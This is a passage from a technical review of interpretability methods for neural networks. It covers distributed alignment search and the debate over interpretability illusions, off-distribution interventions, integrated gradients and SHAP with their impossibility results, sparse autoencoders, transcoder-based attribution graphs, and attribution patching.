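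*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), a method for finding the right direction. The researcher first chooses a variable, such as whether the repeated name comes first, and works out what the model should answer if this variable took its value from the other input. DAS then rotates both activations with a matrix, swaps a chosen number of coordinates, rotates the result back and runs the rest of the network. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to make the predicted answers more likely, while the network's weights stay fixed. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions after which the network gives the predicted answer.

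A network with two neurons shows why the rotation matters. It computes whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, are both 1. Its neurons hold the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs "yes" if the neurons sum to more than 1.8. On the inputs (0, 1) the neurons are (−0.34, 0.94), and on (1, 1) they are (0.60, 1.28). To change the first input from 0 to 1 inside the network, we could copy the first neuron from the (1, 1) run into the (0, 1) run. This gives (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to 1.54, so the output is still "no". If we instead undo the rotation in both runs, copy the first coordinate across and rotate back, we get (0.60, 1.28), and the output becomes "yes". The network represents the first input separately, along a direction that mixes the two neurons.

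The original method requires the researcher to choose how many coordinates to swap. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a later version, Boundless DAS, that learns this number too.

### A pathway that natural inputs never use

DAS selects directions by their effect on the output, so it may find a direction that has the desired effect but that the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows this problem in a network that copies a number *x*. Its hidden layer is *h* = (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is 2*h*₂ + *h*₃, which equals *x*.

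The first hidden number varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is causally disconnected. The second is dormant because it is 0 on every input, though it would affect the output if it changed. Only the third passes the signal on to the output.

The hidden layer is (5, 0, 5) when *x* = 5 and (1, 0, 1) when *x* = 1. Patching the first number from the *x* = 5 run into the *x* = 1 run gives (5, 0, 1) and an output of 1, so the output doesn't change. Patching the second number also changes nothing, because it is 0 in both runs. Patching along the direction halfway between them, *v* = (1, 1, 0)/√2, does change the output. The two activations differ by 4/√2 along *v*, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had patched the third number. The disconnected first number supplied the difference between the inputs, and the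 patch transferred half of it to the dormant second number, which affects the output but is 0 for every natural input.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to find a direction for the name-position signal in each of two places between the S-inhibition heads that write the signal and the name movers that read it. The first was the MLP in the ninth layer, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little to the task, and the second was the residual stream after that layer. The MLP has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 independent directions in its neuron activations have no effect on its output. In the residual stream, they counted a direction as disconnected if the three name movers do not read it when computing their attention scores.

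The table gives the average drop in the logit difference and, in brackets, how often the model switched to the wrong name. A drop of 100% would mean that the two names have equal logits on average.

| What the patch replaced | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% (4.2%) | 140.7% (74.8%) |
| Only the connected part of that direction | 13.5% (0.2%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |
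| Only the disconnected part | 0% (0%) | 13.9% (0.4%) |
| The whole activation | −8% (0%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect when its disconnected part is removed, and patching the whole MLP activation makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. In the residual stream, patching the direction, the direction without its disconnected part, or the whole activation reverses the model's preference on average. Makelov and colleagues tested the directions on new names and sentence templates, so DAS had not just overfitted to its training examples. They even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

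Makelov and colleagues consider another explanation, in which the MLP contains two meaningful signals that normally cancel and the patch changes only one of them. The figures in the table can't rule this out. The researchers find it less likely because such directions appear even with random weights, and because strong signals seem unlikely to cancel almost perfectly. They expect similar directions in most MLPs between two parts of the network that communicate through the residual stream.

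The illusion may also explain why researchers can make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome by changing the weights of one MLP, even in a layer that does not seem to store the fact. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues closely approximated such edits with interventions along single directions. When they removed the disconnected parts of those directions, the interventions lost almost all of their effect on the answer. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the layer stored the fact.

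### The dispute over the illusion

Several inventors of DAS rejected the word "illusion". *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) argues that real representations vary along directions that the next layer ignores, so a faithful direction may well have a disconnected part. It concludes that removing this part is a bad test.

Their example is the third hidden number in the toy network, which everyone agrees is genuine. The part of the direction (0, 0, 1) that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this shorter vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, which is 20% of the way to 5, so the genuine direction seems to fail.

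This failure comes from the length of the vector. If we rescale it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the hidden layer becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5. Rescaling therefore removes the failure, although Wu and colleagues expected it to make the result worse. But the illusory direction then passes the test too, because only one direction in this network affects the output, and the connected part of every other direction points along it. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the genuine one. So the test cannot distinguish the two directions in the toy network, although it may be informative for an MLP with 768 outputs.

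Wu and colleagues also think the experiments found too little to count as an illusion. The MLP patch switched only 4.2% of answers, which they read as a failure to find any structure, since they report about 85% accuracy for DAS on another task. A percentage drop in the logit difference can look large even if no answer changes. For example, lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the logit difference. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that a single part of the model seldom decides an answer alone, and that three parts with this effect would reliably switch it.

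The objection to the experiments on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction in those experiments on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction only has to make the model return the second fact's answer, and that it would probably not work for other facts.

When Wu and colleagues repeated the name-position search, they got similar numbers, about 70% accuracy in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. No single head in the ninth layer gave an accuracy above zero, and even the two most important heads together stayed below 20%, so the signal seems to be spread over many heads. The two groups largely agree on what happens when one patches the MLP, but disagree on whether a pathway that works only under intervention is a discovery about the network or a misleading result. Makelov and colleagues have the better case if the question is how GPT-2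 small normally identifies indirect objects, because patching the whole MLP doesn't weaken the answer.

### How far interventions move a network from its natural states

The toy example works because the patch creates a combination of values that no input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show that such combinations are hard to avoid. Suppose the natural activations for a class fill a circle of radius *r* around the origin. If we take the first coordinate from (*r*, 0) and the second from (0, *r*), both on the circle's edge, we get (*r*, *r*), which is outside the circle, *r*√2 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that for almost any shape except a box aligned with the axes, some such swap gives a point outside the natural region.

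They also tested three methods in language models: adding the average difference between two classes of activations, replacing activations with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites them as combinations of a few learned directions), and Boundless DAS. All three produced activations that differed from natural ones by more than natural samples differed from each other. Three examples are too few to show how often this happens across the field, but they suggest that such off-distribution activations are common.

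Grant and colleagues call a departure harmless if it doesn't affect later computation, as when a patch adds a vector that the next weight matrix maps to zero. They call it pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway that is inactive on natural inputs. In one of their small networks, a unit outputs *h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄ if this sum is positive and 0 otherwise, and the sum is never positive on natural inputs. One input of class B has the activation (0, 0, 1, 0). Adding the average difference between the classes changes it to (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which turns the unit on, and that unit alone makes the network answer "A". On another input of class B, the same addition produces "A" through a unit that is also active on natural class A inputs.

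A departure can also look harmless in the contexts a researcher tests but change the network's behaviour in others. Whether it matters also depends on the claim. A change that leaves a layer's output the same doesn't affect conclusions about that output, but it can make conclusions about each neuron's contribution wrong.

Grant and colleagues reduced these departures by adding a term to the DAS training objective that rewards staying close to natural activations with the intended properties. With a small weight on this term, Boundless DAS kept its accuracy. But hidden pathways may still be active even when the activations are closer to natural ones, and Grant and colleagues had no general method for telling harmful departures from harmless ones.

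### Planting hidden pathways

Testing such a method requires knowing which interventions succeed for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, made this possible by planting hidden pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit turns on only above a threshold slightly higher than any value the benchmark prompts produce, so the models' answers to those prompts stay the same. If an intervention produces a new answer that disappears when the pathways are switched off, the intervention succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

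Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions. The tasks included choosing between singular and plural verbs, and choosing "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". They first tested whether false successes lie further from natural activations than genuine ones at the intervention site. Their score, AUROC, is the probability that a measure rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one, so 0.5 is chance. On the gender task, two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, which means false successes were usually closer to natural activations than genuine ones were. This may partly reflect the design, since a small overshoot is enough to trigger many of the planted units. Other measures taken at the intervention site did better in some models but were inconsistent.

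In their own test, Liu and Chen check whether the new answer after an intervention depends on later MLP neurons being outside their normal ranges. For every later MLP neuron, they record the range of its activation at the last token in natural runs that give the same answer. They then repeat the intervention while clamping each of these neurons to its range. If the new answer depends on out-of-range activations, clamping should remove much of the logit difference. The score is the amount removed, divided by the typical logit difference on natural prompts.

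Clamping worked well when the planted pathway made individual neurons behave unusually, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 1.00. Some of that success is almost automatic, since clamping a new unit that is always inactive on natural prompts switches it off. In a harder version, the pathway acted through 128 existing neurons and kept each within its normal range, so only their combination was unnatural. Clamping then scored 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models. Moving the activations towards similar natural ones before clamping raised the score to 0.73–0.85 in several cases, but the gender task in Qwen2.5-7B stayed at chance.

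DAS often found the planted pathways. On the gender task, when a pathway made individual neurons behave unusually, 81–100% of DAS's successes got most of their effect from it. For verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the share was at most 7%, perhaps because the model's own signal was easier to find there. In GPT-2 small, penalising unnatural activity in later layers during training cut the share on the gender task from nearly all to under 5%, and DAS still succeeded in 87–89% of cases. When Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the directions that carry most of the genuine signal, the penalty no longer helped much. DAS succeeded less often, but nearly all of its remaining successes on the gender task came from the planted pathways.

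### Checking unmodified models

Planted pathways show what a test can detect, but not how often similar pathways occur in real models. Liu and Chen therefore applied the clamping test to the same four models without planted pathways. They counted a success as suspicious if clamping removed more than a typical natural logit difference. For ordinary patches, average differences and unrestricted DAS, at most 0.8% of successes were suspicious in any model and task.

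Restricted DAS is more likely to find an unnatural route. In Pythia-6.9B, Liu and Chen excluded only the strongest direction of variation and the direction that ordinary DAS had found. DAS succeeded 2,232 times under this restriction, and none of these successes was suspicious. In Qwen2.5-7B, the same restriction produced 49 suspicious successes out of 154 for verb agreement and 10 out of 71 for gender. All the suspicious successes came from interventions at the last token and involved neurons that are normally active but had left their usual ranges. Liu and Chen call them candidates because nobody knows which mechanism the unmodified model would use, and because clamping can trigger compensation in later layers.

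The low rates elsewhere are evidence only against pathways that this test can detect. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold detected 80–94% of false successes when individual neurons left their ranges, but at most 2.6% when they stayed within them. The test also doesn't cover attention heads or earlier token positions.

### What a successful patch supports

A successful patch shows that changing an activation in a particular way is enough to change the answer on the inputs tested. If the goal is only to control the model, it may not matter whether the change works through a hidden pathway. Claiming that the model normally uses the activation in this way requires evidence of how the signal reaches the activation and which parts of the model use it.

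Makelov and colleagues provide such evidence for the name-position direction in the residual stream. Activations along it differ clearly between the two name orders, and the S-inhibition heads write to it. Its cosine similarity with the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention from one name to the other is 0.78 (where 1 means the same direction), compared with about 0.03 typically for random directions in that space. Because every earlier part must write to the residual stream to affect the last token's later computation, a patch there is less likely to create a route that bypasses the natural signal. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching for directions there instead of inside MLPs.

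A clamping test would add evidence by keeping each later MLP neuron within its usual range at the last token. If the patch still produces the new answer, that answer does not depend on any of these neurons leaving its usual range, which makes a hidden pathway less likely. If the new answer disappears, the patch is weak evidence about the model's normal mechanism, even if it controls the output accurately.

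## Dividing an output among features

Ablation and patching show what happens when someone changes a network's internal state. Attribution methods instead divide one output into scores, one per feature. Researchers first used them on input features, the numbers a network receives, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or the income of a loan applicant. They now apply the same methods to directions inside language models.

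### Integrated gradients and SHAP

The simplest score is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one input feature changes. It can miss a feature that mattered. For example, if a network outputs the smaller of *x* and 1, the gradient at *x* = 2 is zero because a slightly different *x* still gives 1. But changing *x* to 0 would change the output to 0.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoid this by collecting gradients along a path. They choose a baseline *b*, an input meant to contain no information, such as a black image, and move in a straight line from *b* to the actual input *x*. If *f* is the network's output, the integrated gradient of feature *j* is

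IGⱼ = (*x*ⱼ − *b*ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*/∂*x*ⱼ ( *b* + α(*x* − *b*) ) dα.

The score is the feature's change from its baseline value multiplied by the average gradient along the path. In the example, the feature goes from a baseline of 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so it averages ½ and the score is 2 × ½ = 1.

The scores of all features add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*b*), the change in output from the baseline. This property is completeness.

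SHAP (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) is also complete, but it scores each input feature by its Shapley value, as Neuron Shapley does for neurons. Features not yet restored take their values from a background dataset, usually the training data, so the scores add up to the difference between *f*(*x*) and the average output on that data.

With a single baseline, SHAP and integrated gradients agree on linear functions but not in general. For *f* = *x*₁*x*₂², with both features at 1 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give ⅓ and ⅔, while Shapley values give ½ each. Both pairs add to 1, so we cannot use completeness to choose between them. Several proofs use different sets of axioms to single out integrated gradients, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each proof fixes the type of attribution and the path in advance.

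### How the baseline changes the scores

Suppose a network computes the area of a room from its length and width, *f* = *x*₁*x*₂. A room 4 metres long and 2 metres wide has an area of 8 square metres. The three baselines below all have an area of zero, so the scores in every row must add up to 8.

| Baseline (length, width) | Score for length | Score for width |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| (0, 2) | 8 | 0 |
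| (6, 0) | −2 | 10 |

In the last row, the length shrinks from 6 to 4 along the path while the width grows from 0 to 2. The average width is 1, so length scores −2 × 1 = −2. The average length is 5, so width scores 2 × 5 = 10. Shapley values with the same baselines give the same table.

All of these scores are correct, because each row compares the room with a different alternative. But they can't be used to predict how changing a dimension would affect the area. Making the room longer or wider would increase its area, even though length scores −2 in the last row and width scores 0 in the second.

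A black baseline gives every black pixel in a photograph a score of exactly zero, since *x*ⱼ − *b*ⱼ = 0, even if the network recognises an object by its dark outline. A baseline may also be an input the network never learned to handle. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) addresses the second problem by training an 8-billion-parameter language model to fill in masked tokens, so that it learns to handle a mask in place of a word. The scores are still relative to a masked word, not to another word that might have appeared there.

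### Two older tests of saliency maps

For image networks, researchers usually display the scores as a heat map over the picture, called a saliency map. A simple edge detector would highlight the outline of a bird without using the network, so a saliency map that highlights it can look convincing even if it reveals little about the network.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test of whether saliency maps depend on a network's weights. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, either in a single layer or layer by layer until none of the original weights remained, and compared the maps before and after. Since the weights contain everything the network has learned, a map that explains its decisions should change. A second test compares the maps with those from a network trained on shuffled labels. According to the review *Gradient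 based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), the maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, did not depend on the weights or the training data.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the test and found that randomising the weights changed the maps from every method that leaves the gradients unmodified. For integrated gradients on an Inception network, randomising just the last layer brought the rank correlation with the original map close to zero. The results also depended on how the weights were randomised.

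A more serious objection is that the test's result depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing several objects, and trained one network to recognise the digit in each picture and another to recognise the shape. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test, because its maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from those of a random network. It may therefore have failed the original test partly because any reasonable map would highlight the same object in those pictures.

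Newer methods still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that randomising the weights of its image classifier substantially changes the maps. This shows that the maps depend on the weights, but they could still highlight the wrong pixels.

Hooker and colleagues proposed a different test in 2019, which removes the top-ranked pixels from all the images and trains a new network on what is left. The test retrains because the original network's accuracy might fall only because the damaged images differ from those it was trained on. If the retrained network's accuracy falls more than it does when random pixels are removed, this suggests that the ranking found pixels that are informative about the label. But that result tells us more about the data than about the original network. Suppose a bird's head and its tail each identify the species, and the original network uses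 only the head. A correct ranking puts the head first, yet a network retrained on images with the heads removed can learn to use the tail and be just as accurate.

### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether scores can answer the questions people use them for, such as whether a higher income would improve someone's chance of a loan. Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. When the output is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, a linear method gives each feature the score it would get from its own function alone.

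Take two ways in which the output might respond to a feature near its current value, such as rising and falling. A user sees only the scores and applies some rule to decide which response the model has. Let sensitivity be the rule's lowest probability of answering "falling" over all models that fall, and specificity its lowest probability of answering "rising" over all models that rise. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

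Tossing a coin would achieve equality, with ½ for both, so no rule based on the scores can guarantee a better result than guessing.

The proof needs two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the range the user is asking about. A black image usually satisfies this, and for SHAP one sufficiently different training example is enough.
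- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any of the responses in question with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this, but linear models do not, and for them the scores are informative.

Suppose a model has one feature, *x*, with value 1 and baseline 0, and we want to know how the output responds as *x* goes from 0.9 to 1.1. Model A outputs *x*, so its output rises over this range. Model B's output climbs from 0 to 1.1 as *x* goes from 0 to 0.9, then falls as 2 − *x*. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness requires a score of 1 for both, even though their outputs move in opposite directions over the range we care about. We can also obtain any score we like, without changing a model's behaviour near 1, by changing its output at the baseline.

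The theorem concerns the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues also offer two kinds of evidence against assuming that the scores work better on the models training produces. For models of the form *ax*ⁿ − *x* with a randomly drawn *a*, they prove that the score has the wrong sign for between a quarter and half of the models, under a mild condition on the baseline. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. For 20 test examples, they compared the scores with how the output changed when they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing, both at predicting which direction would raise the output and at predicting whether the feature mattered much.

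Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did better on tabular data, but no method beat guessing on images. The image result is weaker evidence about how people normally use saliency maps, because it treated single pixels as features and most users care about regions. The theorem, however, does extend to groups of features.

Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define the task exactly and then query the model. To find out whether a watermark affects a diagnosis from an X-ray, a user can change the watermark's pixels many times and record the diagnosis. They contrast this approach with a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival in the trial. That inference is unsafe because a feature can score zero and still affect the output, as the width of the room does in the second row of the table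 above. Direct queries take many runs, though, and the answer depends on which changes the user tries, much as an ablation's result depends on the replacement value.

### Features learned by sparse autoencoders

Inside a language model, it isn't obvious what the features should be. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. On the superposition hypothesis, this happens because the model represents more properties than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. It takes an activation vector *a* and computes

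*z* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*a* + *b*ₑ) and *â* = *W*_d *z* + *b*_d,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrices to make *â* close to *a*, with a penalty on the size of *z* that keeps most of its entries at zero. Each entry of *z* is the activation of one learned feature, and the matching column of *W*_d is that feature's direction. The difference *a* − *â* is an error that no feature accounts for.

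As Šekrst and Geld (2026) stress in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, this objective does not reward features that people can understand. Researchers label the features afterwards by looking at the texts that activate them most, and a label may describe only something that correlates with the feature. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) cite a modern counterpart of the randomisation test, a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues. It found that common measures of a sparse autoencoder's quality, including automated interpretability scores, could be similar for trained transformers and for transformers with random weights.

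In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (October 2026) tested whether attribution scores identify the learned features that influence a model, using GPT-2 small and a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features in layer 7. They trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the feature activations at the last token, and used SHAP and related methods to divide the probe's output among the features. For comparison, they increased each of 116 features in GPT-2 itself and measured the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful".

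The table gives Spearman correlations between the scores and these effects. An asterisk marks results that remain significant after correction for multiple tests. "Gradient × input" multiplies the gradient at the actual input by the distance from the baseline.

| Probe | Score | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP, integrated gradients, gradient × input | 0.256* | −0.054 |
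| Linear | Probe weight | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| Small neural network | SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| Small neural network | Integrated gradients | 0.278* | −0.046 |
| Small neural network | Gradient × input | 0.197 | −0.031 |

The paper reports four significant results out of eight for the linear probe, but three of them are the same result, because all three attribution methods reduce to one formula for a linear function. With the neural probe, the methods gave different scores but still agreed with each other (0.42 to 0.80) more than any of them agreed with the interventions. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that they have found the features that matter.

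The low correlations are partly due to the comparison itself. The SHAP scores divide the output of a probe, while the interventions change GPT-2's predictions, and a probe can rely on information that the model does not use. Predicting "wonderful" over "awful" is also a different task from classifying a review. A fairer test would use SHAP to divide the same logit difference that is used to measure the interventions' effects.

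For the linear probe, a feature's average SHAP score is its weight multiplied by the difference between its mean activation on the 2,000 test reviews and its mean on 100 background reviews. Both samples come from the same collection, so the difference should be close to zero and its sign mostly chance. This explains why the average score failed to predict direction. The weight alone, without this difference, predicted it best.

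Among active features, unaveraged scores for individual reviews correlated weakly and positively with the direction of the effect of ablation (0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural probe), while the averaged scores correlated negatively with it. The individual scores were no better than the averaged ones at predicting the size of the effect.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences to change their sentiment. When they added a sentimental clause, the scores distinguished the features that changed from those that didn't (AUROC 0.79, where 0.5 is chance). When they deleted a sentimental word, the scores were close to chance (0.52). They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Another reason may be that most features are inactive on most texts, so a feature that the deletion turns off ends up near its baseline and receives almost no score.

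### How attribution graphs work

A sparse autoencoder describes an activation at one point in the network. Tracing how one layer's features influence a later layer's requires going through the MLPs in between, whose response depends on everything else in the input. A transcoder removes this difficulty by learning to predict an MLP's output from its input using sparse features, so that it can replace the MLP. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found that they performed at least as well as sparse autoencoders on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability.

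*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a replacement model in which such features take the place of all the MLPs, while the attention heads stay the same. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. The largest version for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active per token on average.

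To explain one answer, they adapt the replacement model to a single prompt:

1. They run the original model and fix every attention pattern and every rescaling factor at the values they take on this prompt.
2. They add a constant error term to each replaced MLP output to make up whatever the features missed. All activations and logits now match the original exactly.
3. They compute how much each active feature contributes to each later feature and to the output.
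4. They delete the nodes and connections with little influence on the answer, which typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the behaviour explained.

The result is an attribution graph. If a feature *s* has activation *a*ₛ and each unit of activation adds *w* to the input of a later feature *t*, the connection from *s* to *t* has strength *a*ₛ*w*. For example, an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 give a connection of strength 1.5. Steps 1 and 2 make everything between the features linear, so the connections into *t* add up exactly to its input, apart from constants. They therefore satisfy completeness, and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero for every active feature would give the same numbers. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) extends the construction to models that generate images.

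Attributions can add up to the whole output and still leave out an important step. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which a model continues with "Sally". Their attribution graph shows that the answer comes from the earlier "Sally". Because the graph treats attention patterns as fixed, it doesn't show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came just before it. The graphs also omit inactive features by default, so they miss cases where the model answers because something suppressed a feature that would have made it decline.

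### Testing a graph in the original model

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so conclusions about the original model need separate tests. Without the error terms and fixed attention, the largest replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. These prompts were hard because the team excluded tokens that the original predicted with more than 80% confidence. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement between a 0.6-billion-parameter model and its replacement, but it used its own task prompts, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

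Ameisen and colleagues also intervened on features in the original models. For "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one pathway for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, as expected from the graph, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. But when they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91 rather than the 92 expected from 6 + 6.

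For a broader check, they ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts. The influence of one feature on another, summed over all paths in the graph, had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect in the original model. They also made the same small changes in both models. One layer later, the resulting changes in internal state pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew quickly over further layers.

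This supports short stretches of a graph reasonably well, but long chains much more weakly. Some of the agreement is also automatic, because with attention fixed in both models, suppressing a feature must change the next feature it connects to by roughly the predicted amount. Only the later effects test the predictions. The team usually changed whole groups of features, often setting them to the negative of their normal values, and reported the range of layers with the largest effect.

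Birardi and Paulo ran a stricter comparison in Gemma-2-2B without fixing attention. They grouped graph features by concept, then suppressed the groups for one city, state and capital and amplified those for another. This redirected the model to the intended capital in 72.8% of 2,450 pairs. The success rate was 0.7% with random features from the same layers and 4.2% with features chosen only for their influence in the graph. On the first names of painters, grouped features succeeded 18.9% of the time. The grouping captures something about the concepts, but Birardi and Paulo amplified features by a factor of 20 by default and searched for a better strength when that failed. Interventions this strong can change a model's output through a different computation from the one it normally uses.

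### The same output by a different mechanism

The replacement could match the original's outputs perfectly on all the training data and still compute them differently. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) compares this to sorting, where many algorithms produce the same sorted list.

An MLP can replace each number in a list with its absolute value, using |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). On the list (1, −2, 3), three of its units are active. If this list is very common in the training data, a transcoder can reduce its sparsity penalty by using a single feature that detects the whole list and outputs (1, 2, 3). This gives the right output and a simpler description, but misrepresents how the MLP computes that output. If the 1 were changed to a 4, the memorised answer would be wrong.

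Training can also favour cross-layer transcoders that skip intermediate steps. Suppose one MLP turns "Dallas" into "Texas" and a later one turns "Texas" into "Austin". A single "Dallas" feature can write "Texas" to the first MLP's output and "Austin" to the second's, which requires fewer active features than following the two steps. The graph would then show "Dallas" leading directly to "Austin". *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at ICML in 2026, demonstrates this in a small network of logical operations whose true circuit is known. The transcoder represented a deep circuit as a sum of shallow ones while still matching its behaviour.

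Ameisen and colleagues traced the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" with two kinds of transcoder. Separate transcoders for each layer gave a path of seven "Copenhagen" features in a row, with "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other. A cross-layer transcoder collapsed this chain into features of the first layer. The resulting graph is easier to read, but it leaves out part of the mechanism if the two also reinforce each other across layers in the original model.

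Interventions on the original model can expose such a shortcut. If "Austin" comes straight from "Dallas", changing the "Texas" representation should not affect the answer. In an experiment that Šekrst and Geld discuss, Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, suppressed the "Texas" features and inserted "California" ones. The model answered "Sacramento", which is evidence that it uses the state as an intermediate step. Šekrst and Geld add that the changed features still belong to the transcoder, so the test reduces the dependence on the replacement model but does not remove it.

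*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes how well a transcoder reconstructs each MLP from how well the whole replacement model reproduces the original, including its response to perturbations. According to the paper's subtitle, many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". Where this is true, the feature at least corresponds to a unit in the original model.

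## Estimating intervention effects from gradients

Interventions on the original model can answer questions that attributions leave open, but each intervention needs its own run. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) reports that the language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens. Patching them one at a time would take 2.7 billion runs, and averaging over a hundred prompts would take a hundred times as many. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates all the effects for one prompt from three passes through the network.

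### One gradient in place of many runs

Let *a* be a component's activation on the clean prompt, *a*′ its activation on the corrupted prompt, and *M* the measure of behaviour, such as the logit difference. The exact effect of patching the component is Δ = *M*(*a*′) − *M*(*a*), where all later parts respond as usual. Attribution patching estimates it as

Δ̂ = (*a*′ − *a*) · ∂*M*/∂*a*,

with the gradient taken at the clean activation. One run on each prompt gives *a* and *a*′ for every component. A backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, then gives ∂*M*/∂*a* for every component at once.

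The estimate is exact if *M* is linear between *a* and *a*′. In the earlier example of a flat gradient, *M* = min(*a*, 1), patching *a* from 2 to 0 has an estimated effect of −2 × 0 = 0, although the output falls by 1. Patching *a* from 0 to 2 gives an overestimate instead. The gradient at 0 is 1, so the estimated effect is 2 × 1 = 2, but the output rises by only 1.

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applies attribution patching to the connections between components. Its method, edge attribution patching, scores each connection by multiplying the change in what one component sends to another by the gradient at the receiving end. It then keeps the connections with the largest absolute scores as the circuit. On one graphics processor, the method can score all 32,491 connections of GPT-2 small on 100 examples in 1.6 seconds.

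The method fails completely if *M* is the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions. This divergence is never negative and is zero when nothing has changed, so the clean run is at a minimum, where every gradient is zero. Syed and colleagues therefore used measures such as the logit difference. A later variant averages the gradient over several inputs between the clean and the corrupted one, as integrated gradients do. *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that this also helps when the gradient at the clean input is small for other reasons.

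### How closely the estimates match exact patching

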